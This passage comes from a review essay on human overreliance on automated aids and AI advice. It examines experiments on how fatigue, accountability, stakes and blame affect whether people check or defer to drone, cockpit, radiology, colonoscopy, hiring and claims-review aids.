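The same people also did the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, without automation, at the other time of day. At 5 a.m. they noticed 64% of the red warning lights, compared with 85% at 5 p.m. The drop appeared only when the joystick task was difficult. They did not do significantly worse on the joystick, radio or fuel tasks at 5 a.m.

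This matters for monitoring aids, because people have to notice any fault the aid misses, just as they had to notice the red lights. Fatigue might therefore cause more omission errors even if it does not cause more commission errors. Clegg and colleagues also cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that sleep loss harmed simple reaction and monitoring tasks more than complex ones.

### Two hours with four drones

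People can get worse at catching an aid's failure the longer they work, as Molloy and Parasuraman found when people had other work to do. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues tested whether time on task also changes how often people accept an aid's advice in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (2016). *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) reports the full results.

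The experimenters had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, and kept the workload low so that the students would get bored. The aid suggested answers in two tasks. In the easier task, students counted the diamonds among other shapes on a map. In the harder task, they checked whether the aid had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, and then authorised or refused a strike. The aid was right 86.7% of the time for half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

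The students became much less engaged, and after 45 minutes they let more images expire without opening them. On the tank task, they accepted the aid's advice less often as time went on, especially if they had the less reliable aid. Acceptance showed no clear trend on the counting task. It should have risen if tired people save effort by accepting whatever the aid suggests. Compared with how often the aid was right, students accepted its advice too often at first and too rarely by the end.

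Wohleber and colleagues suggest that students treated judging the aid as one more task, and stopped doing it when they got tired. Another possibility is that the students learned how often the aid was wrong. Learning could explain why acceptance fell faster with the worse aid, but not why students ended up accepting too little. The measure combines acceptance of right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether overreliance fell.

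Accuracy on the tank task recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see from the map that the mission was nearly over. The quick recovery suggests that they had become unwilling, rather than unable, to make the effort.

### When the automation makes people sleepy

In driving, automation can itself cause fatigue. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, in *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, put 60 people in a driving simulator, where they either drove manually or supervised an automated car. Trained observers rated their sleepiness from signs such as long blinks and yawning. Among people who had slept normally, those in the automated car were moderately sleepy on average after about 35 minutes, while those who drove manually never became more than slightly sleepy. Some people in the automated car fell asleep.

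Participants who had slept five hours or less got sleepy sooner than normal sleepers. Half of those in the automated car were at least moderately sleepy after 25 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for those who drove. But the short sleepers took part between 8 p.m. and midnight, and the normal sleepers in the morning or afternoon, so the difference between the two groups could be due to short sleep, the time of day, or both.

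NASA researchers found similar results in three experiments with 48-minute drives. People felt sleepier, showed more signs of nodding off and reacted more slowly when they supervised the car than when they drove it. These effects were stronger in people who had slept less.

These experiments measured alertness rather than how carefully people checked the automation, but people who fall asleep can't check it at all. The results probably differ from those with AutoCAMS because Reichenbach's students had an alarm every few minutes and something to do between alarms, whereas the people supervising a car could go for a long time without having to act.

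Fatigue could also increase reliance by making people switch automation on. According to NASA, some pilots say they use the autopilot as a backup when they are sleepy. The students in Reichenbach's experiment couldn't make that choice because the experimenters decided when the aid was available.

### Long shifts and AI advice

There is very little evidence on whether people rely more on AI advice late in a long shift. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, called for research on how AI might affect radiologists' fatigue and found few studies of any method for reducing errors due to fatigue.

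The closest thing to a test of shift length is *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022), which tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, after duty days of more than 12 hours. Each operator used an aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. Among the most tired operators, trust ratings were about 5 points higher for the more accurate aid, compared with 1.4 points among the moderately tired and 0.4 among the least tired. But the 22 operators were split across two aids and three levels of fatigue, so each group averaged fewer than four people. There was also no rested group, because nobody volunteered to take part on a day off.

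*The less you sleep the more you trust robots, says new study*, from Science in Poland, reports that students who had slept less trusted a prototype Mars rover more. This correlation is weak evidence that lack of sleep caused the greater trust. The ratings also measure trust, and people can trust an aid and still check it.

Radiologists working without AI do worse at night. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a study of 10,090 body scans in which radiologists made clinically important errors on 2% by day and 3% at night, with more errors in the second half of the night shift. In a smaller experiment, 12 radiologists read bone X-rays on a normal workday and after a night shift. After the night shift, they spent 45% longer looking at each image but diagnosed them less accurately, according to AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance*.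 Like Clegg's early group, tired professionals may take more care without getting better results.

Tired radiologists may become more cautious as well. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) reports that, later in the day, less experienced radiologists were more likely to call women back for further imaging. If they applied the same caution to AI advice, they might question an AI's "all clear" more often but also accept more of its false alarms.

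Colonoscopy trials provide some evidence from real patients. In *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined two randomised trials, with 1,780 patients in total, and compared procedures that ended early in a morning or afternoon session with those that ended in the last two hours of a session. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

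| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| AI that marks polyps on the screen | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| AI that monitors how the doctor withdraws the scope | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could overcome the decline, because no AI group had a significant difference between early and late procedures. But with polyp marking alone, detection fell by 10.6 percentage points, more than the 8 points without AI. That group had only 268 patients, which may be why the fall was not significant (p = 0.08). The decline disappeared only in the groups with the AI that monitored withdrawal, which suggests that part of the problem was hurry rather than tiredness. Comparisons between the rows are rough, because two of them include patients from an earlier trial whose doctors were less experienced.

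Another trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found that AI polyp marking raised detection by 11.0% before noon and 15.6% after. But neither trial can show whether doctors relied on the AI more as the day went on. To find out, researchers would need to know how often doctors missed polyps that were visible on the screen but that the AI hadn't marked.

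The same test would be easier with stored images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a 2026 study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye tracking showed that they also examined those images less. Repeating that experiment at the start and end of a shift, with and without the AI, would show whether the drop in sensitivity is larger after a long shift.

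## Does making people answer for their work reduce errors? The first experiments

In an experiment from 2000, people who expected to justify their accuracy checked an aid more and made fewer errors than people who believed nobody was recording their results. An experiment with airline pilots, mostly by the same researchers, found no significant effect. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that people can rely less on an aid when they have a reason to, but it is less clear that having to justify themselves was the reason.

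### Why having to explain might help

The idea that accountability reduces errors came from social psychology. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock asked people to make judgements and told some of them they would have to justify their decisions. Wilkins (2019) summarises the results in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received and were less likely to blame someone's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain.

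The first of these results matters most for automated aids, because an aid's message is often the first thing a person learns about a problem. Someone who gives that message less weight has more reason to check the gauges. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues were testing accountability in simulated flights by 1994, when they published a one-page report, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*.

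### Accountable for what?

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the main experiment in 2000. They gave 181 non-pilots the W/PANES simulation, with its joystick task, map, gauges and fallible aid. They told one group that its performance was not being recorded. Each of the other four groups expected to justify something different: overall performance, accuracy, speed of response, or how well they kept the joystick target centred. Participants could check the aid's directives on a second screen, so the experimenters could measure how much they checked.

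People accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked more and made fewer omission and commission errors than the group whose results supposedly went unrecorded. People accountable for speed or tracking checked less than that group.

Being watched was not enough to make people more careful with the aid. All four accountable groups expected someone to look at their results, yet two of them became less careful. This makes sense given what those two groups had to justify. Pressing the button that the aid suggests is quicker than opening a second screen first, and looking at a second screen means looking away from the joystick target.

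This fits effort regulation well, since people protected the part of the work they expected to answer for. It conflicts with a simple version of the weak responsibility account, in which any kind of accountability would restore checking. The account can still explain the result if people feel responsible only for what they will be asked about.

The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, an idle person gains 2 units on average from a check and loses 1 by making it, so checking is worthwhile. If their manager judges them on speed and the delay loses them another 2 units, they lose 3 by checking and do better to skip it. An employer who measures only how fast people work could therefore increase overreliance without changing the aid, the deadline or the number of tasks.

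### Was the effect large enough to matter?

The five groups averaged about 36 people. In another of Skitka's experiments with the same simulation, people had six chances to make each kind of error, and the standard deviation was about 1.9 errors. If the 2000 results varied as much, two groups of 36 would have to differ by about 0.9 errors out of six to reach statistical significance. Comparing the two careful groups with the other three combined would lower that threshold to about 0.6. By this rough calculation, accountability prevented roughly one or more errors for every six chances to make one, although experiments of this size tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

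A drop of that size in omission errors would also show that accountability reduced the harm done by the aid, even without an unaided comparison group. In the experiment with eighty students, those working unaided missed an average of only 0.18 of the six events. Accountability could hardly have improved on that, so a drop of 0.6 among people with an aid must come mostly from accountability reducing the aid's effect. This assumes that the events were about as easy to notice in both experiments. If the second screen made them harder to spot, unaided people would have missed more, and accountability might have helped them too.

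### Pilots who felt accountable

Two years earlier, in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported a similar test in *Automation bias*, with about 25 airline pilots who all flew aircraft with computerised cockpit displays. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors than those who did not.

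The researchers did not decide which pilots would feel accountable, so the two groups may have differed in other ways from the start. The comparison therefore can't establish that accountability works as long as people really feel it. Suppose that feeling accountable has no effect, and that 12 of 24 pilots are careful people who check the aid 80% of the time, while the other 12 check it 30% of the time. If nine of the careful pilots and three of the others say they feel accountable, the pilots who feel accountable will check the aid 67.5% of the time on average, and the rest 42.5%.

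| | Careful pilots | Less careful pilots | Average rate of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they feel accountable | 9 | 3 | 67.5% |
| Say they do not | 3 | 9 | 42.5% |

The pilots who feel accountable check 25 percentage points more often, although the feeling does not affect how often they check. Random assignment prevents this by putting about as many careful pilots in one condition as in the other. The randomized comparison, which showed no significant effect, is therefore a better test of cause than the comparison based on how accountable pilots felt, even though the second gave the more interesting result.

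The pilots' performance could also have affected how accountable they said they felt. If they rated themselves after the flight, those who had just checked everything would find it easy to say they had felt accountable, while those who had made a bad mistake might prefer to say they had not. The analysis was also post hoc, meaning the researchers chose the comparison after the experiment. If they looked at answers to many questions, one of them could have matched the errors by chance.

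Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had reported a similar result in a 1996 conference report, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Across "two sample populations", people who perceived themselves as accountable were significantly less prone to automation bias in a simulated cockpit. Perceived accountability has the same weakness here as in the pilot study, although the title suggests that accountability caused the improvement. The two populations may well be students and pilots, since the same researchers published an experiment with each. If so, the conference report probably describes some of the same data and should not count as separate confirmation.

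Skitka's experiment with eighty students found another such correlation. Among the students with an aid, those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66), which are strong correlations for psychology. But the students answered after the session, and those who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more of both kinds of error (0.44 and 0.59). They may have followed the aid because they had handed over responsibility, or because they thought it was good at the job and then described that as handing over responsibility.

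### Why did accountability not help the pilots?

Possibly accountability did reduce errors and the experiment was too small to detect the effect. With about a dozen pilots in each condition, even a drop from 60% to 30% in the share making a particular error would usually not be statistically significant. Combining several errors in the analysis would help somewhat, but not enough to rule out a moderate benefit.

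Another possible explanation is that professional pilots already feel accountable. They answer to their airline and to regulators, and a serious mistake can end their career or their life. Having to justify a simulated flight to a researcher adds little to that. Students taking part for course credit start with much less at stake.

If this is right, the accountability pilots already feel is not enough to make them check. The pilots in this experiment appear to be the same ones who nearly all shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, so neither their sense of duty nor the experimenters' instructions can have protected many of them. An airline would be wrong to assume that its pilots need no help because they already feel responsible.

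The pilots also had training and habits that the students lacked. They may have learned to act at once on a fire warning, in which case expecting a later interview would come too late to change much. The two experiments also used different simulators and numbers of participants, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### A good aid and a poor one

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied both accountability and the aid's reliability. Fifty-two students searched for targets in a simulated combat task, in which a mistake could mean missing an enemy or firing on their own side. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

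Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability can therefore improve performance and offset the harm done by an unreliable aid. This is reasonable, because people who do their own searching should be less affected by the aid's quality. But two groups can also end up performing equally well because the better one got worse.

The formula for copying an aid, introduced for search under a deadline, shows how. Suppose that students are right on 75% of images when they search for themselves, that they normally copy the aid on 60% of images, and that accountable students ignore it completely.

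| Share of images correct | 60% reliable aid | 80% reliable aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the aid on 60% of images | 66% | 78% | 12 points |
| Always search for themselves | 75% | 75% | None |

Accountability removes the whole difference in accuracy between the aids, raising accuracy by 9 points with the poor aid and lowering it by 3 with the good one. An organisation with a poor aid would therefore gain from making its staff accountable. One with a good aid would lose slightly, unless accountability also made staff search more carefully and raised their accuracy above 75%.

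The experiment was also small. If each student worked under one combination of aid and accountability, each group had about 13 students, which is very few for detecting whether the effect of accountability depended on the aid. A larger version of the experiment should include students who search with no aid, to show whether accountability makes people use the aid more sensibly or just search harder.

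### Would a clear goal have been enough?

People usually perform better with a specific goal than when told to do their best. This raises an objection to the 2000 experiment. Telling people that they will have to justify their accuracy also tells them that accuracy is what matters, and they might have checked just as carefully if the experimenters had only asked them to be accurate. People accountable for speed or tracking checked carelessly, which supports the objection, since they too seem to have done what the instructions implied was important.

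The results for the group accountable for overall performance are harder to explain this way. These participants also checked more and made fewer errors, but their instructions did not single out the aid's errors, since overall performance includes speed and tracking as well as accuracy.

In another experiment, Skitka tested the effect of directly instructing people to check the aid. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and all of them learned that the aid was fallible. The experimenters told one group that it could verify the aid's directives and a second that it had to. They told a third group that it had to verify them, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

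| Training | Commission errors out of six |
|---|---|
| Can verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Instructing people to verify did not by itself significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages. Explaining the errors reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. So people don't necessarily check more when told to, which suggests that a clear instruction can't fully replace accountability.

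This is fairly weak evidence. The must-verify group made 0.53 fewer errors than the first group, give or take about 0.9, so the true effect could be zero or more than one error out of six. The larger effect would be comparable to the smallest effects that the accountability experiment could have detected. An instruction to verify is also narrower than a goal of being accurate. A student who resented checking every message, or forgot to, could still try hard to be accurate if that were the goal.

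*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in hiring. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, there were 93 participants, and the dashboard showed a suitability score, information about the applicant's education, abilities and personality, and their conversation with a chatbot. Participants had to open more detailed pages to verify what it showed.

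Some participants received only general information about the system. Others were also told that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues expected both additions to increase checking, partly because of the 2000 experiment, but only the warning about errors did. People who checked more also tended to choose better applicants.

Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation to do something, from accountability, which is being ready to explain to someone what one did. This distinction may explain why the two experiments' results differ. A recruiter can accept that a decision is theirs and still copy the dashboard's ranking because nobody will ask how they reached it, whereas a recruiter who expects that question needs an answer. The results are therefore compatible, although Kupfer and colleagues could also have missed a modest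 benefit because they had only about 31 people for each kind of instruction.

In both Skitka's and Kupfer's experiments, explaining how the aid could go wrong worked better than assigning a duty. It is also cheaper for an employer than interviewing staff about their decisions. Nobody in these experiments received both, so it is unclear whether accountability would further help people who already understand the errors.

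### A control group whose results did not count

The most serious weakness of the 2000 experiment is its comparison group. People who learn that the computer is not recording their work have little reason to make an effort, so the accountable participants might have looked careful only because the others had stopped trying. Few employees believe their work is unrecorded in this way. Most assume that someone could look at it, even if nobody has asked them to justify it.

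Two facts suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. The groups accountable for speed and tracking checked even less than the unrecorded group, so the unrecorded group had not given up checking. And students in Skitka's other experiments followed most of the aid's wrong directives, though nobody had suggested to them that their results would be thrown away. Students therefore make many errors under ordinary instructions, but the 2000 experiment did not test whether accountability would prevent them.

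Wilkins had the same problem in an experiment with 40 people, who played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions, while the others believed that Wilkins was collecting no data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), the published version of the study, reports that the accountable players shared more. But the partners' combined score did not differ significantly between the groups. Sharing with an automated partner also differs from checking its advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about overreliance.

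The study tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. Wilkins points out that in earlier experiments the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure, and people often comply with authority. A nurse or a drone operator may not see a supervisor for hours. The result suggests that people still change their behaviour when nobody is nearby. However, the same players did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions, and this rating was the study's only direct measure of accountability. Wilkins tested 11 outcomes, and the three significant ones were all closely related scores from the game.

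Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A student can stay careful for an hour before an interview, but a radiologist who expects to be asked about one case in a thousand might start checking less within weeks, after seeing how rarely anyone asks.

Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, from 2000 and 2017, and both had favourable results. The list leaves out the study of pilots, in which accountability had no significant effect. Anyone who relied on the list would overestimate how well accountability works for professionals.

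### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to separately vary the goal, the need to justify oneself and whether the results count. Five groups would be enough for a first test. The table shows how many commission errors out of six each group might make if only one explanation were true, assuming 4 errors for careless work and 2.5 for careful work.

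| What the experimenters tell the group | If a clear goal is what helps | If having to justify oneself is what helps | If unrecorded people simply stop trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are not recorded | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Results are recorded | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Results are recorded, and accuracy matters most | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Results are recorded, and you will have to justify your overall performance | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
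| Results are recorded, and you will have to justify your accuracy | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 2000 experiment included the first, fourth and fifth groups. The fourth group did better than the first, which counts against the explanation that a clear goal was the only thing that helped. The other two explanations predict the same pattern for all three groups, so the second group is important for telling them apart, and it is also the closest to an ordinary job.

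About 26 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 1.5 errors, if errors vary as much as they did in Skitka's experiment. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 100 per group, or 500 people in all. The experimenters should also record how often people reject the aid's correct advice and how much slower they become, and include groups that do the same work without an aid.

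Professionals need a different comparison, because experimenters cannot make an experienced airline pilot indifferent to mistakes. But they can vary how private the results of a simulated flight are. They could promise some pilots that nobody would ever link their names to their results, and tell others that their airline's training captain would go through the flight with them. If pilots check as much as they do because they feel accountable, those promised anonymity should check less. If both groups check equally little, something other than a lack of accountability is causing their errors.

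The interview should also vary, since the captain could ask a pilot to explain how they reached a decision or ask only whether it turned out right.

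## When does accountability help, and when does it make people defer more?

Accountability tends to make people more careful if they learn of it before they decide and don't know which answer their audience prefers. Otherwise it can lead them to choose whatever is easiest to defend, which may be the aid's answer. Few experiments have tested this with automated aids, and their results are mixed.

### Timing and the audience's views

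*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Sluga's dissertation on accountability and decision making, *Hour of Judgment*, says the most promising kind of accountability begins before people see the evidence and involves an audience whose views they don't know.

The theory behind these conditions is that people want approval and want to avoid mental effort. If they know what their audience thinks, they can win approval with little effort by agreeing. If they don't know, they have to anticipate objections from several sides, so they consider the evidence more carefully. If they have already committed themselves, they put their effort into defending what they did.

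Sluga describes two of Tetlock's experiments that support this. In one, people giving their opinions on controversial issues leaned towards their audience's view if they knew it, and thought in more complex ways if they didn't. In the other, accountability reduced the undue influence of early evidence, but only among people who learned they were accountable before they saw any evidence.

Professionals also adapt to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. It concludes that accountability can lead managers to emphasise information that the people they answer to will find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

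An organisation that uses automated aids can easily tell staff in advance that they will have to justify their decisions, but hiding the views of the people who will judge them is harder. If a hospital has just bought a diagnostic program and praised it in a staff newsletter, a doctor who expects to explain a decision to the managers knows that they will welcome agreement with the program. If the program has recently embarrassed the managers, the doctor knows that they will welcome scepticism. In either case, the doctor can please them without looking harder at the scan.

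### Process and outcome accountability

Suppose an AI marks an insurance claim as fraudulent, but the file contains a receipt suggesting the claim is genuine. Under process accountability, the reviewer has to explain to a manager how they decided, including which documents they read and how they interpreted the receipt. Under outcome accountability, the manager asks only whether the decision turned out to be right. If the claim was fraudulent, a reviewer who rejected it without opening the file would satisfy a manager who asks only about the outcome, but couldn't give a good explanation of how they decided.

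Process accountability therefore seems more likely to encourage verification, and most early experiments on judgement favoured it. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, describes this research and what it overlooks. In one influential experiment, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, people estimated probabilities more accurately when they had to justify their process. Sluga points out two weaknesses in it. The experimenters promised the outcome group a reward for the five most accurate people, which may have encouraged risky guesses, and they excluded a comparatively large number of people from that group.

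Sluga's own experiments did not find a consistent advantage for either kind:

- People learning to make predictions from several clues were somewhat more accurate under process accountability, but the difference was much smaller than in the experiment that Sluga was repeating.
- Process accountability did not improve people's estimates of probability.
- When people had to combine past information with feedback on their decisions, those accountable for outcomes were slightly more accurate. Those accountable for their process did not search more thoroughly.
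- On puzzles that require a sudden insight, the results were mixed.

Sluga concludes that the differences between the two kinds of accountability are small, variable and as likely to favour one as the other. One explanation is that the effects depend heavily on context, and that researchers published results favouring process accountability more readily than other results. Sluga considers this explanation credible enough to justify more replications, citing Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who could not reproduce an earlier finding that process accountability makes people less likely to persist with a failing plan.

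These experiments weaken the case for assuming that process accountability will reduce overreliance, but they can't show that it fails to, because none of them involved an automated aid. The third result is particularly relevant because process accountability can reduce overreliance through verification only if it makes people look at more information.

Sluga reports that outcome accountability works better than process accountability when the process is a specific rule that doesn't suit the task. If the insurer's rule is to follow the AI unless a document proves it wrong, the reviewer can follow the rule perfectly and still reject a claim that is probably genuine.

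### When agreeing is easier to defend

A reviewer who answers only for outcomes may follow the AI even after careful checking. If they agree with it and turn out to be wrong, they can say that the system made the same mistake. If they overrule it and turn out to be wrong, the mistake is theirs alone. A reviewer who wants to minimise expected blame should agree when

chance that the AI is right > blame for wrongly agreeing ÷ (blame for wrongly agreeing + blame for wrongly overruling).

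If wrongly following the AI and wrongly overruling it bring equal blame, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame should agree whenever the AI is more than 50% likely to be right, which also minimises errors. But if wrongly overruling it brings three times as much blame, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%. A reviewer who concludes from the receipt that the AI has only a 30% chance of being right will then still follow it. Over ten such cases, they will make about seven errors, compared with about three if they had trusted their own reading of the file.

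More checking would not help this reviewer, who has already read and understood the receipt. Process accountability might help, but only if the manager doesn't accept "the AI said so" as a sufficient reason.

People make defensive decisions like this in other settings. Sluga cites a study by Artinger and colleagues of a large German public administration, where managers chose a second-best option to protect themselves in about one in four of their most important decisions in the previous year. Doctors order unnecessary tests that could protect them if a patient does badly.

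The closest experiment with an algorithm supports the idea, but only indirectly. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others were reporting its value on a business loan application that a loan officer would examine. After their first estimate, they received advice from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, always 6% below that estimate, and then gave a final one.

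The table shows the average weight that participants gave the advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it completely. Some also learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other averages.

| Adviser | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, accuracy not given | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm, 90% accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |
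| Human, accuracy not given | about 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Human, 90% accurate | about 0.67 | 0.79 |

Without information about accuracy, people gave the algorithm more weight when someone else would examine their estimate. For example, if people first estimated $300,000 and the algorithm advised $282,000, their final estimate would average about $287,000 when it was for the lender and about $290,500 when it was for the decision to sell.

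If people lowered their estimates for the lender simply to avoid seeming to exaggerate, they should also have given more weight to the human agent's low valuation, but they hardly did. However, by a rough calculation, the difference between the algorithm and the human falls just short of statistical significance, and Aghazadeh and colleagues had not specifically predicted that people would give more weight to the algorithm.

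The researchers suspected that people use algorithms to look objective, so they ran another experiment in which 101 people chose an adviser for the loan application. When asked for an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% when asked for an accurate one. The evidence for this difference is borderline, but participants also rated algorithms as slightly more prone to error than humans, and humans as more prone to bias. Some may have chosen the algorithm because its advice would look fair, not because they expected it to be more accurate.

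Because the house had no correct value, these experiments measured how much people relied on the advice, but not whether they relied on it too much. The pressure to justify using the advice was also mild. On a seven-point scale, people reporting to the lender rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82, compared with 3.44 for those deciding whether to sell. To test defensive agreement directly, researchers could give people advice that is sometimes wrong, ask them privately how likely it is to be right, and see whether accountable people follow advice they doubt.

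### Recruiters who expected to explain themselves

In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, the responsibility instruction did not increase checking. The distinction between responsibility and accountability can't explain this, because participants also learned from the instruction that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. They therefore knew in advance that they were under process accountability, and they did not know their audience's views.

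Participants, most of them psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and only the detailed pages revealed these errors.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Suitable applicants chosen, first job | Suitable applicants chosen, second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
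| Also told they were responsible and would explain their reasoning | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |
| Also warned about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |

People who saw the warning opened significantly more detailed pages for the first job, but neither addition significantly improved people's choices. Every group chose more than four suitable applicants out of five on average, so there was little room for improvement.

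These results do not rule out an effect of accountability. The responsible group opened 2.2 more detailed pages than the group with general information, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more, which includes the 6.9-page increase that the warning produced. By a rough calculation, the difference between the warned and responsible groups is not statistically significant either.

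Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so an extra sentence about responsibility adds little. The responsible group did report feeling more responsible, averaging 3.50 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but that feeling may not have been strong enough to change their behaviour. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that people improve when they are responsible for the process but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This is less plausible, since participants were instructed to expect questions about their reasoning.

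The warning and the responsibility text are also hard to separate, because the warning told people to check all relevant information and the responsibility text said they were legally obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment. A warning also helped in another task, in which people classified tissue samples with a biased AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that it reduced their tendency to pick up the AI's bias.

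Accountability can make people more accommodating towards an AI. In the game where players could share resources with an AI partner, León and colleagues report that the accountable players, who were more generous, took longer over their decisions and scored worse, while the AI scored better. A generous strategy may be easier to defend in an interview than a selfish one.

### Do higher stakes have the same effect?

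Stakes are what someone could gain or lose from a decision, whether or not they have to justify it. A person betting their own savings in private has high stakes but no accountability, while a trainee may have to explain their work on a practice exercise even though little depends on the result.

Tripling the blame for both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the AI's advice would not change the threshold for agreeing with it, because the ratio between the two would stay the same. But checking the advice would be worth more effort, because each mistake would bring more blame. If a check usually reveals whether the AI is wrong, higher stakes should therefore reduce overreliance.

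Johnson (2026) found the opposite in *Raising the Stakes*. Fifty-two people diagnosed a fictional bone disease in 40 images of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that diagnosed 28 of them correctly. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a £1.50 bonus, which they would start to lose if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50 and the threshold was 90%.

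With the AI, the high-stakes group took longer over each image but was no more accurate. It also gave more wrong answers on the images the AI got wrong. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the correct answer in 42% of cases in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

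Money can't easily explain the extra deference. Following the AI every time would have given 70% accuracy. That would have lost people in the high-stakes group their whole bonus, which fell to zero at 75%, while people in the low-stakes group would have kept about two-thirds of theirs. Johnson suggests that the images were complex enough to make people unsure of their own judgement, so they turned to the AI under pressure. Checking an image without reaching a clear answer also gives worried people more time to doubt themselves.

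In Johnson's low-stakes group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time was associated with roughly triple the odds that someone kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong. In the high-stakes group, the odds ratio was 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1, meaning that decision time made no difference. These estimates don't support Johnson's further conclusion that high-stakes participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

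The experiment is too small to be conclusive, and it is unclear how strongly participants felt the stakes. Both groups rated the importance of the diagnosis at a median of 5 out of 5. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also raised the stakes of an ordinary task and found that pressure improved people's use of AI advice under some conditions and worsened it under others. Explaining the advice sometimes offset the harm. Neither study therefore supports a general rule that people use AI more sensibly when the stakes are higher.

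### When observers blame the user

Accountability could also make people rely too little on a good aid if their audience expects too much of them. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested how users and onlookers judge the user's contribution. In each of 30 pairs of engineering students, one student decided whether simulated factory items were defective while the other watched. Each pair used two aids, one right about 87% of the time and the other about 69%. The students themselves were about as good as the weaker aid at telling the items apart.

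Douer and Meyer measured the user's responsibility as

uncertainty about the user's answers once the aid's output is known ÷ uncertainty about them without it.

The measure is 0% if the user always follows the aid and 100% if the user's answers are unrelated to its output. It is not the share of decisions the user makes independently. For example, a user who rejects half of the items and agrees with the aid 89% of the time, both when it recommends rejecting an item and when it recommends accepting one, scores about 50%.

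| | Weaker aid | Better aid |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility if the user behaves optimally | 69% | 12% |
| Users' actual responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Users' rating of their responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the user's responsibility | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Users should have followed the better aid almost all the time, but they overruled it too often. By a rough calculation from the averages, they were right on about 81% of items with it, but would have been right on 87% if they had always copied it. The observers recognised that users contributed less with the better aid, but the observers' ratings fell by only 1.1 points, while the users' own ratings fell by 2.

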